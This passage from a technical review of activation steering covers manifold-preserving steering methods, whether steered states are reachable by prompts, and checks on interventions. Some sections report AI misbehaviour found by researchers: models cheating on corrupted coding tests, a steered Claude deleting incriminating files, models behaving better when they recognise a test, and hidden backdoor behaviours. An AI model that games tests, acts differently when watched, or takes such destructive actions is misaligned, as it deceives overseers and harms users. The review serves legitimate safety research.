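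Larger GLPs generate activations that more closely match natural ones. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the Fréchet distance between generated and natural activations fell from 0.68 with a 0.5-billion-parameter GLP to 0.53 with a 3.3-billion-parameter one, still well above the floor.

Luo and colleagues also checked how much the procedure damages unsteered activations. Adding and removing noise raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's prediction loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for SAE reconstructions. For the version trained to follow instructions, which neither the GLP nor the SAE had seen, the increases were 0.086 and 0.222. The repair is therefore fairly harmless, but this doesn't show that the GLP describes activations better than the SAE, because the GLP's increase depends on t₀ and would be zero with no noise.

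They then tested the repair on 500 SAE features, on vectors for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, and on vectors for positive and negative sentiment. In each case they varied the steering strength and scored its effect and the text's fluency. With the GLP, the effect was stronger at the same fluency.

The GLP seems to weaken the steering. In one comparison for the evil persona, repaired steering at strength 3 had the same fluency as ordinary steering at strength 2. But comparing at equal fluency indicates that the GLP does more than weaken it. Otherwise, ordinary steering at a smaller strength would match both the effect and the fluency of repaired steering, and it didn't.

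Fluency can still be poor at these strengths. Both methods scored 34 out of 100 in that comparison. The scores also don't measure whether the model did what the user asked. In one example, the researchers asked the model to solve a cubic equation while steering it towards proper nouns and dates. Ordinary steering produced a list of letters and numbers that looked like multiple-choice answers. Repaired steering produced a story about the equation's place in the history of computing. The story fits the feature better, but neither response solves the equation.

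### Limiting the push

A simpler approach is to adjust the strength to each activation. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, collect prompts on which a model already shows the desired behaviour, reduce their activations by PCA, and compute the mean μ and covariance Σ. If z is a new activation and w the steering vector, both in the reduced space, they choose the largest α that satisfies

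(z + αw − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z + αw − μ) ≤ d²

where d is the Mahalanobis distance within which 95% of the examples fall. This is a quadratic inequality in α, so a formula gives the answer directly at each layer and token position.

Suppose μ = 0, Σ = 1, d = 2 and w = 1 in one dimension. An activation at −5 gets a strength of 7, and one at −1 gets a strength of 3, so both end at 2, the far edge of the target region. Despite the method's name, the result isn't always in distribution. In two dimensions, with a region of the same radius, steering along the first axis can miss the region. An activation at (−5, 3) never gets closer than 3 to the centre, so the method stops at the nearest point, with a strength of 5, which is still outside the region. The reduced space also keeps only 40% of the variance, and the limit doesn't restrict changes outside that space.

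Vogels and colleagues compared the method with vectors of fixed strength and with MERA, an earlier adaptive method, in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their score is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrects, and is negative if steering makes the results worse. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is to a language model. Fluent text usually has lower perplexity, but repetition can lower it too. The table averages the published results for the six models on three open-ended tasks.

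| Method | Steering score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

In-Distribution Steering changed behaviour most, but steering with fixed vectors produced slightly more natural text, as measured by its lower perplexity.

In-Distribution Steering also steered more strongly on average. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, its strength averaged between 0.12 and 0.33 across layers and positions, depending on the task, while the fixed strength of 1 averaged 0.08. Strength alone can't explain the better score, because raising the fixed strength to 1.5 lowered the score on average. A fixed strength of 1 can average 0.08 only if most layers or positions weren't steered at all, so the methods probably also differed in where they steered.

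In the same model, loosening the distance limit made steering slightly more effective, which counts against a simple manifold explanation. If steering failed because activations left the target distribution, a looser limit should have made it less effective. The limit may still preserve the quality of the text, but this test measured only the steering score.

MERA shows that adapting to the input isn't enough by itself. It raises an activation's projection onto the steering vector to at least a threshold λ, using

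α = max(0, (λ − v·h) / ‖v‖²)

The researchers chose λ on a dataset of spam messages and used that value for every task. On the open-ended refusal task, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's perplexity rose to 27.5, and steering reversed every answer that was correct without it.

Activation capping works in the opposite direction. It lowers a projection that is too high and leaves the others alone. For a vector v of length 1 and a threshold τ,

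h ← h − max(0, v·h − τ)v

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) compares capping with uniform addition, which adds the same vector to every token's activation, as ways to reduce reward hacking. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating, along with the original problems to check its ability.

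One of their vectors was the difference between the model's average activations when it planned to cheat and when it declined to. The projection onto this vector fluctuated sharply shortly before the model cheated, which suggested that removing the peaks might be enough to prevent cheating. Without intervention, the model cheated on 27% of the corrupted problems and solved 75% of the original ones. Capping the projection reduced cheating to 3% or less without a significant loss of ability.

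Meek and colleagues describe capping as a smaller disturbance than uniform addition. Capping changes only the activations that exceed the threshold. If, for example, 5% of tokens exceed it by an average of 2 units, capping moves activations by an average of 0.1 across all tokens, while adding a vector of length 2 moves every activation by 2.

Yet the best result came from adding the same vector at every token of the model's reasoning. The researchers optimised the vector to make cheating continuations less likely and honest ones more likely. Adding it reduced cheating to 0%, and the model solved 82% of the original problems. This method was also the most effective on 309 test questions outside programming. Choosing the direction well therefore mattered at least as much as keeping the change to the activations small.

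Adding written rules against cheating to the prompt reduced cheating to 2%, about the same as capping. A prompt can produce only reachable activations, so by that standard this is the most natural intervention. Meek and colleagues expect prompts to become less reliable over long tasks, but that concern is about instructions losing their influence, not about unnatural activations.

Capping doesn't ensure that an activation stays on the manifold either. If natural activations lie on a circle of radius 1, as those for weekdays roughly do, capping the first coordinate of (1, 0) at 0.5 gives (0.5, 0), which is inside the circle.

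### Was the manifold the problem?

The GLP provides the best evidence that staying near natural activations was at least partly responsible for the improvement. The repaired and unrepaired versions use the same steering vector, and the GLP receives no information about the concept. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama, GLPs trained with more computation modelled activations better and improved steering more. The repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation, when the risk of leaving the manifold should be greatest.

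Some of this benefit could come from something simpler than a learned manifold. In the Gaussian example, the correction depends only on the covariance of natural activations, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. Even a small GLP can probably learn the covariance, so the continued improvement with size suggests that finer structure also matters. Testing a correction based on the covariance alone would show how much of the benefit comes from the covariance and how much from the finer structure.

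Another limitation is that the GLP treats each token position separately, so it can produce activations that are individually plausible but don't fit together or don't suit the prompt. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest modelling several tokens together and giving the GLP the clean activation as a guide, so that the repair loses less information.

One concern with fitted curves is that centroids are averages, and an average of natural activations need not be natural. Wurgaft and colleagues grouped weekday problems by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20, and found that the centroids in the 70-billion-parameter Llama formed a series of circles stacked roughly like a cylinder. Larger numbers made the model less certain, and steering around the circles for the first three groups kept the days in order at different levels of uncertainty. A single curve through the overall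 averages would have mixed these circles. Finer grouping reduces this problem, but the researcher has to know which variable to group by.

A larger limitation is that these experiments differ from the ordinary steering whose failures motivated them. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that ordinary steering produces incoherent text and side effects because it treats a curved space as flat. But their straight lines stay between two centroids, whereas ordinary steering often adds a vector as long as the activation itself at every new token. They also measured only the next word, on tasks where the answers have a known order, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether concepts such as refusal or sycophancy have a comparable geometry. The experiments therefore don't show that following a straight line is what makes strongly steered text incoherent, even if it is the wrong path from Monday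 to Thursday.

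## Does steered behaviour show what a model would do on real inputs?

Safety researchers sometimes steer a model to find out what it might do without steering. For example, if a model misbehaves when a vector suppresses its internal representation of being tested, they may conclude that it would also misbehave in real use. Mishra and colleagues object to such inferences. They argue that steering almost always puts a model in an internal state that no prompt can produce, so successful steering doesn't show that a prompt could produce the same behaviour.

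### The argument that no prompt reaches a steered state

Let h and h′ be activations at the same layer from two different prompts. Adding a steering vector v to h gives h′ only if v = h′ − h, so exactly one vector works for each pair of activations. There are countably many prompts, so there are countably many such vectors. A vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being one of them.

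Real steering vectors aren't random. The usual difference between average activations depends on the same parameters Θ as h and h′ do. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat the squared distance between the steered state and the natural one as a function of those parameters:

g(Θ) = ‖h′(Θ) − h(Θ) − v(Θ)‖²

A transformer with smooth units is real-analytic in its parameters, meaning that its output equals its Taylor series around every point, and so are v and g. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, so a single parameter setting with g > 0 shows that g is zero only on a set of measure zero. Mishra and colleagues construct such settings by hand, with most of the weights set to zero. A match therefore has probability zero if the initial parameters come from a continuous distribution. Mishra and colleagues use earlier work to extend this result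 to models trained for a finite number of steps.

| Steering vector | Main assumptions | Conclusion (almost surely) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Parameters and vector come from continuous distributions | No prompt matches the steered state |
| Difference between averages | At least two prompts in each set, with varied lengths and no token position where a whole set agrees | No prompt matches the steered state |
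| Chosen to force a match at one position | The same vector is added at every position | The match fails at the next position |

The assumption about tokens is less realistic than it seems, because chat models put every prompt in a template, so all the prompts in a set usually begin with the same tokens. The conclusion probably still holds, since tokens common to both sets tend to cancel in the subtraction.

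The minimum of two prompts matters more, because with one prompt in each set, v is just the difference between two natural activations. Adding it at full strength to the activation that was subtracted gives exactly the other prompt's activation. The last theorem also depends on adding the same vector at every position. If a researcher instead replaced a layer's activations at every position with those from another prompt of the same length, the later layers would compute exactly what they compute for that prompt.

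### Trying to recover the prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested the claim on chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used ten prompts for each of two vectors, one that reduces refusals and one that gives the model an "evil" persona. They then used an algorithm called SipIt to try to recover the prompt from the activations. SipIt checks every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position.

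SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural activations in all three models. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time. When the researchers made SipIt choose the nearest token at each position, it usually reconstructed the original prompt, and the model responded to that prompt as it would without steering.

The failure at the first token is weak evidence, because the search compares the steered activation with only one natural activation per token in the vocabulary. The search also covers only prompts of the same length as the original. A longer prompt might produce a similar state at its last token, but SipIt wouldn't find that prompt.

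Mishra and colleagues take the search's return to the original prompt as a sign that steering causes unnatural shifts that no other prompt can reproduce. But we would also expect this result if steering worked as intended. The search changes only the current token at each step, while a persona depends on the context, so a vector that changes the persona shouldn't make one token look like another.

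### Exact and approximate matches

Even a tiny amount of random noise almost surely makes an activation unreachable. But the later layers compute a continuous function, so a small enough change leaves the most probable next token the same unless two tokens are exactly tied for most probable. An unreachable state can therefore produce the same text as a natural one. The plateaus in GPT-2 suggest that even much larger changes can have little effect on the output. To judge whether steered behaviour is realistic, we need to know how close the steered state is to natural ones and whether the later layers respond to the remaining difference. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate reachability to future work.

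The proof also assumes exact real numbers, while computers use finite precision. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, an activation has 2,048 entries, which at 16 bits each allow at most 2^32,768 possible activations. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or roughly 17 bits per token, so there are more prompts of 2,000 tokens than possible activations. Some prompts must then share an activation, and counting alone no longer shows that there are gaps between the reachable states. Prompts may still not reach steered states, because natural activations may occupy only a small part of the space. The researchers' tests gave similar results on a version of the model compressed to 4-bit precision.

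At one point, the paper makes the stronger claim that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour. The theorems can't show this, because different activations can lead to the same text. In one test, the researchers put a steered answer in the prompt and told Llama to copy it. Llama reproduced the answer word for word, but its activations differed from the steered ones.

Their comparison of attacks on seven models also shows the difference between states and behaviour. In six models, an attack that changed only the text made the model comply with 77% to nearly 100% of harmful requests, compared with at least 98% under steering. In the seventh, a Llama model trained to resist internal perturbations, the text attack never worked, but steering worked 91% of the time. Steering was therefore a reasonable guide to the risk from this text attack in the first six models but overstated it in the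 seventh. The theory doesn't distinguish these cases, because it classes the steered states in all seven models as unreachable.

### Steering compared with examples in the prompt

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that steering and prompting have more in common. In their account, a model has a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona that it might adopt. Steering changes the prior belief, and examples in the prompt add evidence. If p is the probability that the model answers as the persona would, then

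log(p / (1 − p)) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the starting log odds. The constants a and γ set the effects of steering and of examples, and α makes each further example count for less.

Suppose a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The model then reaches even odds when √N = 4 − m, so it needs 16 examples without steering, 9 at a steering strength of 1 and 4 at a strength of 2. Near that threshold, a small change in the number of examples or the steering strength can change the model's usual answer.

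Bigelow and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no questions about five personas, such as narcissism, with up to 128 examples. They fitted the four constants to the average behaviour of the 8-billion-parameter Llama and predicted its answers at steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98. They restricted the analysis to moderate strengths because very strong steering no longer changed belief in a consistent direction. They suggest that strong steering pushes activations outside the region where the model represents the belief. In some other models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

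The fit describes the model's outputs and doesn't require examples and steering to share a mechanism. The equation would still hold exactly if examples acted through one set of directions, steering acted through another, and a later layer added both effects to the same logit.

To compare how steering and prompting with examples work inside a model, Mishra and colleagues gave three models up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour and measured how far the activations were from steered ones on the same question and answer. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, even though 32 or 64 examples did change the behaviour. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly. They conclude that the two methods work differently.

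L2 distance is a poor test of this conclusion. Suppose steering moves an activation by a vector v of length 1, and examples move it by v plus a change of length 2 at right angles to v, caused by the examples' other content. The activation's distance to the steered state then rises from 1 to 2, even though the examples have reproduced the whole effect of steering. A more informative test would be to measure the change along v and compare it with the effect of an unrelated prefix of the same length. The results do show that examples and steering put the model in different states, but this is compatible with the belief equation, which concerns only the outputs.

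### Suppressing awareness of a test

AI developers test for misbehaviour with invented scenarios, such as one where the model could delete incriminating files. Recent models often recognise these as tests, so good behaviour in them may not carry over to real use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports experiments that investigate this by steering the model away from representations of being in a test.

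The researchers used 14 vectors. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, for example one that describes a fictional scenario and one that describes a real one. They subtracted one vector at a time, at every token. The table gives the share of unsteered responses that mentioned a test and the rates of misaligned actions.

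| Scenarios | Mentioned a test | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, most effective vectors | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

In the honeypots, all 14 vectors made the model mention a test less often, but most produced misaligned actions in at most 5% of cases, and some produced none. Ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones produced no misaligned actions. If each was run on all 100 prompts, there were 1,000 runs without a misaligned action, so a rate of 8% is unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. It also notes that the model misbehaved less under steering than the older Claude Sonnet 4 did without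 it.

The control has two weaknesses. The random features matched the length of the chosen SAE features but not that of the four contrastive vectors, whose lengths varied. Also, vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. The random features reduced mentions of a test by less, so they may have had less effect on the model's behaviour in general.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that steering with random features also reduced mentions of a test and increased misaligned behaviour in simulated conversations, though less than steering with the chosen vectors did. It attributes some of the effect, but probably not all, to steering pushing the model out of distribution. The vectors were a quarter as long as a typical activation. A vector of that length at right angles to an activation turns it by about 14 degrees, much less than the 40 degrees that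 GPT-2 tolerated in some directions, but Anthropic added the vectors at every token of a long exchange.

Subtracting the effect of random vectors doesn't reliably isolate the effect of lost test awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time without steering, 5% with random vectors and 8% with a vector that suppresses test awareness. Subtraction leaves 3 percentage points as the apparent effect of lost awareness. But if the awareness vector disturbs the model twice as much as a random one, general disturbance could account for the whole 6-point rise.

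Vectors about unrelated subjects may not be a neutral control either. gentic.news reports that a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, raised this doubt when it repeated this kind of steering on the open-weight model GLM-5. The report is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than Anthropic's own admission.

Even a vector with a specific effect may change more than a model's awareness that it is being tested. For example, suppressing the "Fake or suspicious content" feature could make a model less suspicious of fraud. Anthropic considers it possible that its vectors combine test awareness with ethical behaviour, but thinks this is less likely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the features' labels refer to ethics.

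In one steered transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.5 deleted incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic says this lack of reasoning is unusual when models misbehave without steering, and suggests that the steering vector may have put the model in a mode where it takes every available action, or may have damaged its reasoning. If so, the transcript isn't good evidence of how the model would misbehave without steering.

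Steering also leaves in the prompt the implausible details that suggested a test, but the model no longer reacts to them. Real prompts would usually lack those details, so a more direct method is to make the test prompts realistic. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.5 in scenarios that resembled real coding sessions and found no research sabotage. The model still mentioned being in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, so realistic scenarios haven't removed the problem.

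The results for later models are mostly about misuse. *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi's blog post about that model's 2026 system card, quotes Anthropic's finding that steering modestly increased cooperation with harmful instructions and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to assist with misuse in real use than it is in tests, or that it may recognise misuse partly by checking whether it is being tested, which would also protect against misuse in real use. Zvi thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a similar pattern, with limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

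A small change in behaviour is reassuring only if the steering removed the model's awareness of being tested, and fewer mentions of a test don't guarantee that. According to Zvi, steering Opus 4.6 had little clear effect on awareness that the model didn't express. Anthropic says in its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model has significant awareness of tests and doesn't always put it into words. The same doubt applies to *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), where suppressing test awareness didn't increase self-preservation in either of the two models steered.

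Researchers can test steering on a model whose behaviour outside evaluation they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to behave differently under evaluation. If steering such a model restores the behaviour it shows outside evaluation, the method works in at least that case. But a difference that developers train in deliberately may be easier to expose than one that arises by itself.

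### Searching for latent behaviours

A behaviour may be easy to steer because the model represents it well, even if the model isn't inclined towards it. Steering a model towards the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, doesn't show that it already tended to talk about bridges. Some researchers nonetheless treat ease of steering as evidence of a model's inclinations. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that hallucination, deception and power-seeking were among the easiest behaviours to amplify, while formatting rules, such as starting every sentence with a vowel, were much harder. It suggests that the first three are "primitive" drives. But a model can represent deception well because it has read a great deal about it. Hallucination is an especially weak example, since a model with damaged activations may also invent facts.

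Other researchers search for behaviours without specifying them in advance. They add a vector v of fixed length R at an early layer and use an optimiser to find the direction that changes a later layer most:

maximise ‖Z(v) − Z(0)‖ subject to ‖v‖ = R

where Z(v) is the later layer's activations under steering. Random vectors of the same length usually only reword the model's answer, while vectors found this way can produce quite different behaviour. In one test, they brought out behaviours that the researchers had trained a model to show only in response to a trigger.

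The formula doesn't specify a behaviour, so the search is less likely to have built the resulting behaviour into the vector. That is a risk when an optimiser works towards a chosen output, because enough optimisation of a continuous input can make even an untrained network produce a given fact. But a search for the largest change will also favour hidden pathways, if there are any.

Steering a model outside its ordinary activations can help find a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. The trigger is a real input, but ordinary text may never contain it, so a method confined to the activations of ordinary text could miss the behaviour. A behaviour found by steering is best treated as a lead to check. Finding a prompt that produces it would confirm that the model can behave that way on real inputs, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists, because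 there are far too many prompts to try.

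## How can an experimenter check an intervention?

The right checks depend on what the researcher wants to conclude. Suppose a steering vector makes a model refuse questions about building bombs. Someone studying how the model normally refuses would need to check whether the vector works through a mechanism that the model never uses on ordinary prompts. Someone who wants to deploy the vector would need to check whether it also makes the model refuse questions about the history of bombs. Neither check is necessary for a researcher who claims only that the vector can cause refusals.

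### Calibrating a distance

A distance means little until we know how natural activations score on it. Take Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the mean in units of natural spread. For a Gaussian in d dimensions, its square is a sum of d squared standard normal values:

D² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²

Each term has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so D² has a mean of d and a variance of 2d. When d is large, D is close to √d, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. In 4,096 dimensions, almost every natural activation has a D between 62 and 66, so the familiar rule that anything beyond 2 is unusual applies only to a single number.

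| Dimensions | Typical distance | Natural activations beyond 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 14% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 95% |
| 4,096 | 64 | practically all |

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score answers during language model training. The library checks for unnatural patches using a method based on the work of Grant and colleagues. It fits a Gaussian to each component's natural activations, computes the patched activation's Mahalanobis distance, and by default flags any value above 2 "in σ units". The published formula doesn't divide the distance by √d, where d is the number of dimensions, and d is 4,096 for one of the reward models Nadaf tested. If the code follows the formula, it will flag nearly every patch, even one that changes nothing.

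This would also undermine the library's next step, which labels a flagged patch harmless if it changes the reward by less than 10% of the original gap between the better and worse answers, and pernicious otherwise. If every patch is flagged, "pernicious" only means that a patch has a large effect, which is what patching is supposed to find. The library also warns the user when more than 30% of components have pernicious patches. With 64 components, 20 large effects would trigger the warning even if every activation were natural.

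Dividing D by √d would not fix the threshold. Natural activations would then score about 1, and a patch would have to reach a raw distance of 128 before the library flagged it. Pushing a typical activation L standard deviations along a new direction gives

D² = 4,096 + L²

so L could be as high as 110 without a flag.

A better threshold comes from the scores of natural activations, such as their 95th percentile, which is about 65.2 here. These activations must be separate from those used to estimate the mean and covariance. With 8,192 Gaussian samples in 4,096 dimensions, the samples used for the estimate score about 64, but new ones score about 90. With fewer samples than dimensions, the estimated covariance has no inverse.

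Even a calibrated distance can miss a large change in one direction, because natural variation in thousands of other directions hides it. In this example, a typical activation could move 12 standard deviations along one direction before D passed 65.2. Researchers should therefore also compare the activation's projection onto the edited direction with the projections of natural activations. A shift of 12 standard deviations would be obvious in that comparison.

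Nadaf reports no results from the distance check, but at least one patch should have been examined more closely. Patching the first MLP block changed the reward by 30.3 for one pair of answers, in a category where the average gap between the better and worse answers was 6.4. Replacing the whole answer would change the reward by exactly that pair's gap. The patch copies activations by position, so it can give one word the first-layer output of an unrelated word. Nadaf says the effects in early layers are large because later layers can't make up for the loss, but the unnatural mixture could also be responsible. The library's project page, *reward-lens*, tells users to confirm important claims by patching, so the reliability of patches matters more.

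### Random vectors and several strengths

A natural distance doesn't show that an effect depends on the chosen direction. Random vectors can rule out the possibility that any push of the same size would have done the same, but they have to be a fair match. As the work on SAE errors suggested, that means giving them the covariance Σ of natural activations:

v = c · Σ^½ z

where z contains independent standard normal values and c sets the length. The difference between two unrelated natural activations serves the same purpose and doesn't require an estimate of Σ.

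Vectors with the same length and covariance can still disturb a model by different amounts. One solution is to choose c so that each random vector changes the model's predictions on unrelated text as much as the steering vector does. If the steering vector then has a much larger effect on the behaviour under study, general disturbance is a poor explanation of that effect.

The number of random vectors also limits how strong the conclusion can be, however many prompts the researcher uses. A steering vector that is no different from K random ones still has a 1 in K + 1 chance of producing the largest effect. This chance is 5% with 19 random vectors and 1% with 99. Anthropic's experiments on test awareness used ten random features, which makes it about 9% for each steering vector.

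Random vectors are a weak control for a direction that an optimiser found, because most random vectors have no specific effect. The control should come from the same search. Makelov and colleagues did this by running distributed alignment search (DAS) on an MLP block with random weights.

Testing an intervention at several strengths shows whether its effect occurs within the natural range of activations. The most useful unit of strength is the standard deviation of natural activations along the steering direction. If a shift of one standard deviation changes the behaviour, the effect doesn't depend on an extreme value in that direction. If the behaviour doesn't change until the shift reaches ten standard deviations, the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary inputs.

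A smooth response to strength isn't enough to validate an intervention, though. Nadaf added vectors for six concepts, such as agreement and formality, to a reward model at strengths from −2 to 2. The reward changed in almost perfectly straight lines, which Nadaf takes as a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a direction. But the library adds these vectors at the final layer by default, after which only a normalisation and a weighted sum remain, so almost any vector would produce a straight line. For all six concepts, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine similarity between the vector and the reward weights, so the intervention seems to have measured that similarity again. The same test in an earlier layer would be more informative.

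### Silent units and repaired activations

Experimenters can't use distances or random vectors to rule out a hidden pathway that only the tested direction activates. A more direct check is to record the highest value each unit reaches on natural inputs, then count the units that exceed their records after the intervention. This count needs a baseline too, because a new natural input can also break records. GPT-2 small has 36,864 hidden MLP units, so after 10,000 natural activations, we would expect the next natural activation to break about 3.7 records.

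The researcher can then repeat the intervention while holding every unit at or below its natural maximum. In the small ReLU network built by Grant and colleagues, this would cancel the flip of B1, which depends on a silent unit, but preserve the flip of B2, which doesn't. Projecting onto the convex hull cancelled both flips. Capping the units can still miss a pathway whose activations are each within their normal range but never normally occur together.

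An experimenter can check whole activations rather than single units by repeating the experiment with a manifold-preserving method, such as the GLP repair. If the effect survives, it doesn't depend on whatever the repair removed. If the effect disappears, the result is ambiguous, because the repair may also have removed the intended change. The experimenter can avoid this problem by inserting a complete natural activation from another prompt, although that activation may not fit the rest of the new prompt.

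### A worked case: how confident is the model?

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) combined several of these checks. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the model's own earlier answer, followed by instructions to rate its confidence on a ten-level scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They wanted to know whether the model computes its confidence as it processes the answer or only when it reaches the end of the instructions.

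The newline right after the answer is a good place to test this, because the model hasn't yet read the request for a rating. Kumaran and colleagues steered, patched and ablated the activation at the newline, with the next token as a control, and measured how far each intervention moved the activation. The table gives the results for the newline at layer 25. The natural range is the 5th to 95th percentile of the similarity between natural activations from different prompts.

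| Intervention | Cosine similarity | Natural range |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, strength 2 | 0.999 | 0.998 to 1.000 |
| Steering, strength 5 | 0.992 to 0.994 | 0.998 to 1.000 |
| Patching | 0.999 | 0.998 to 0.999 |
| Mean ablation | 0.999 | 0.998 to 1.000 |

The paper describes all of these values as well within the natural range, which it gives as 0.997 to 1.000 across both positions. But at strength 5, the values fall outside that range at both the newline and the next token. A cosine of 0.998 corresponds to a turn of 3.6 degrees, and a cosine of 0.992 to a turn of 7.3 degrees, about twice as large. The values outside the range don't undermine the study's main finding, because steering also changed the model's stated confidence at lower strengths.

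A cosine inside the range is also weak evidence. Natural activations at the newline are nearly parallel, so they must share a large component, which dominates the cosine. Suppose every activation has a shared component of 100, and the component for confidence runs from −3 to 3. Moving from (100, 3) to (100, −3) stays within the natural values and gives a cosine of 0.998. Moving from (100, 3) to (100, 9) also gives 0.998, even though it takes confidence to three times its natural maximum. Subtracting the average activation before computing the cosine would distinguish the two cases.

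The contrast between the two positions is better evidence than the distance. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the answer with averages, which dropped the model's confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the original activation at the newline recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered −1.4%. If the patch worked only by disturbing the model, we would expect similar disturbances at neighbouring positions to have similar effects. The distance can't test this prediction because it describes the edited activation, not its effect on the model.

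The positions aren't perfectly matched. The patch moved the activation by about 7% of its length at the newline and 5% at the next token, calculated from the published cosines and lengths. This difference is hardly enough to explain the gap in recovery. A more serious possibility is that later layers are more sensitive to any change at the newline. Adding random vectors there would test this, but the study didn't do so.

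Another experiment in the study nearly fills this gap. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the newline activation with one from a different question, choosing donors with either similar or opposite confidence. The inserted activations were all natural and always at the same position, and the donor questions and answers were similar in length. Donors with opposite confidence moved the rating towards their own level, beyond the disruption caused by donors with similar confidence. The table of distances leaves out this experiment, although according to the main text the check covered all four interventions. Some doubt remains because low-confidence donors may also come from more obscure questions.

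These results show that the newline activation can influence the rating. To test whether the model normally relies on it, the researchers used a shorter prompt and stopped the final position from attending to the newline. This changed the first token of the rating in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% when they blocked attention to the token after the newline. With the original longer prompt, blocking attention to the newline had no more effect than the control, perhaps because the information could travel through the many tokens in between.

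In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in text before answering, patching the newline restored confidence but ablating it had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the end of the reasoning text contains the same information. A patch can therefore succeed at a position that isn't necessary for the behavior.

Correlations on unmodified prompts and the effects of interventions are more convincing together than either is alone. On unmodified prompts, six summaries of the answer's token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and adding the newline activations explained another 38 percentage points. But a probe could also predict confidence from the activations at the next token, where steering and patching had no effect.

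### Collateral damage

An intervention can pass all these checks and still have side effects that make it unsuitable for deployment. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) measures one such side effect, the refusal of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The paper calls the four methods it tests activation patching, but they all add vectors to activations, so they are forms of steering.

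Eight open-weight models received 15,314 harmful prompts from public datasets. A classifier called WildGuard, a ranking by a language model and a manual review narrowed the responses to 50 clear failures per model, in which the model gave usable harmful help. For each failure, another language model wrote 29 related prompts. Nineteen were harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations. The other ten were harmless prompts, five with the same structure as the original and five with the same key words.

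WildGuard then classified each response from the steered model as a refusal or not. The table shows results averaged over four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the change in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4% | 98.4% | – |
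| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% | −16.5 |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% | −1.3 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 |

AST adds the same refusal vector for every prompt. CAST (not the method of the same name by Li and Kasneci) adds it only if the prompt's activation resembles those of harmful prompts. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of two vectors to each prompt, and AlphaSteer computes a vector that should be close to zero on harmless prompts.

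CAST had the smallest effect on MMLU but made the models refuse far more harmless prompts than AlphaSteer did. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, CAST lowered the MMLU score by 0.07 points and raised the share of harmless prompts refused by 26.3 points. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, the changes were 0.52 and 22.0 points. Exam questions rarely look like harmful requests, so CAST probably left most of them unsteered, which makes a good MMLU score weak evidence of how the model behaves when the vector is active.

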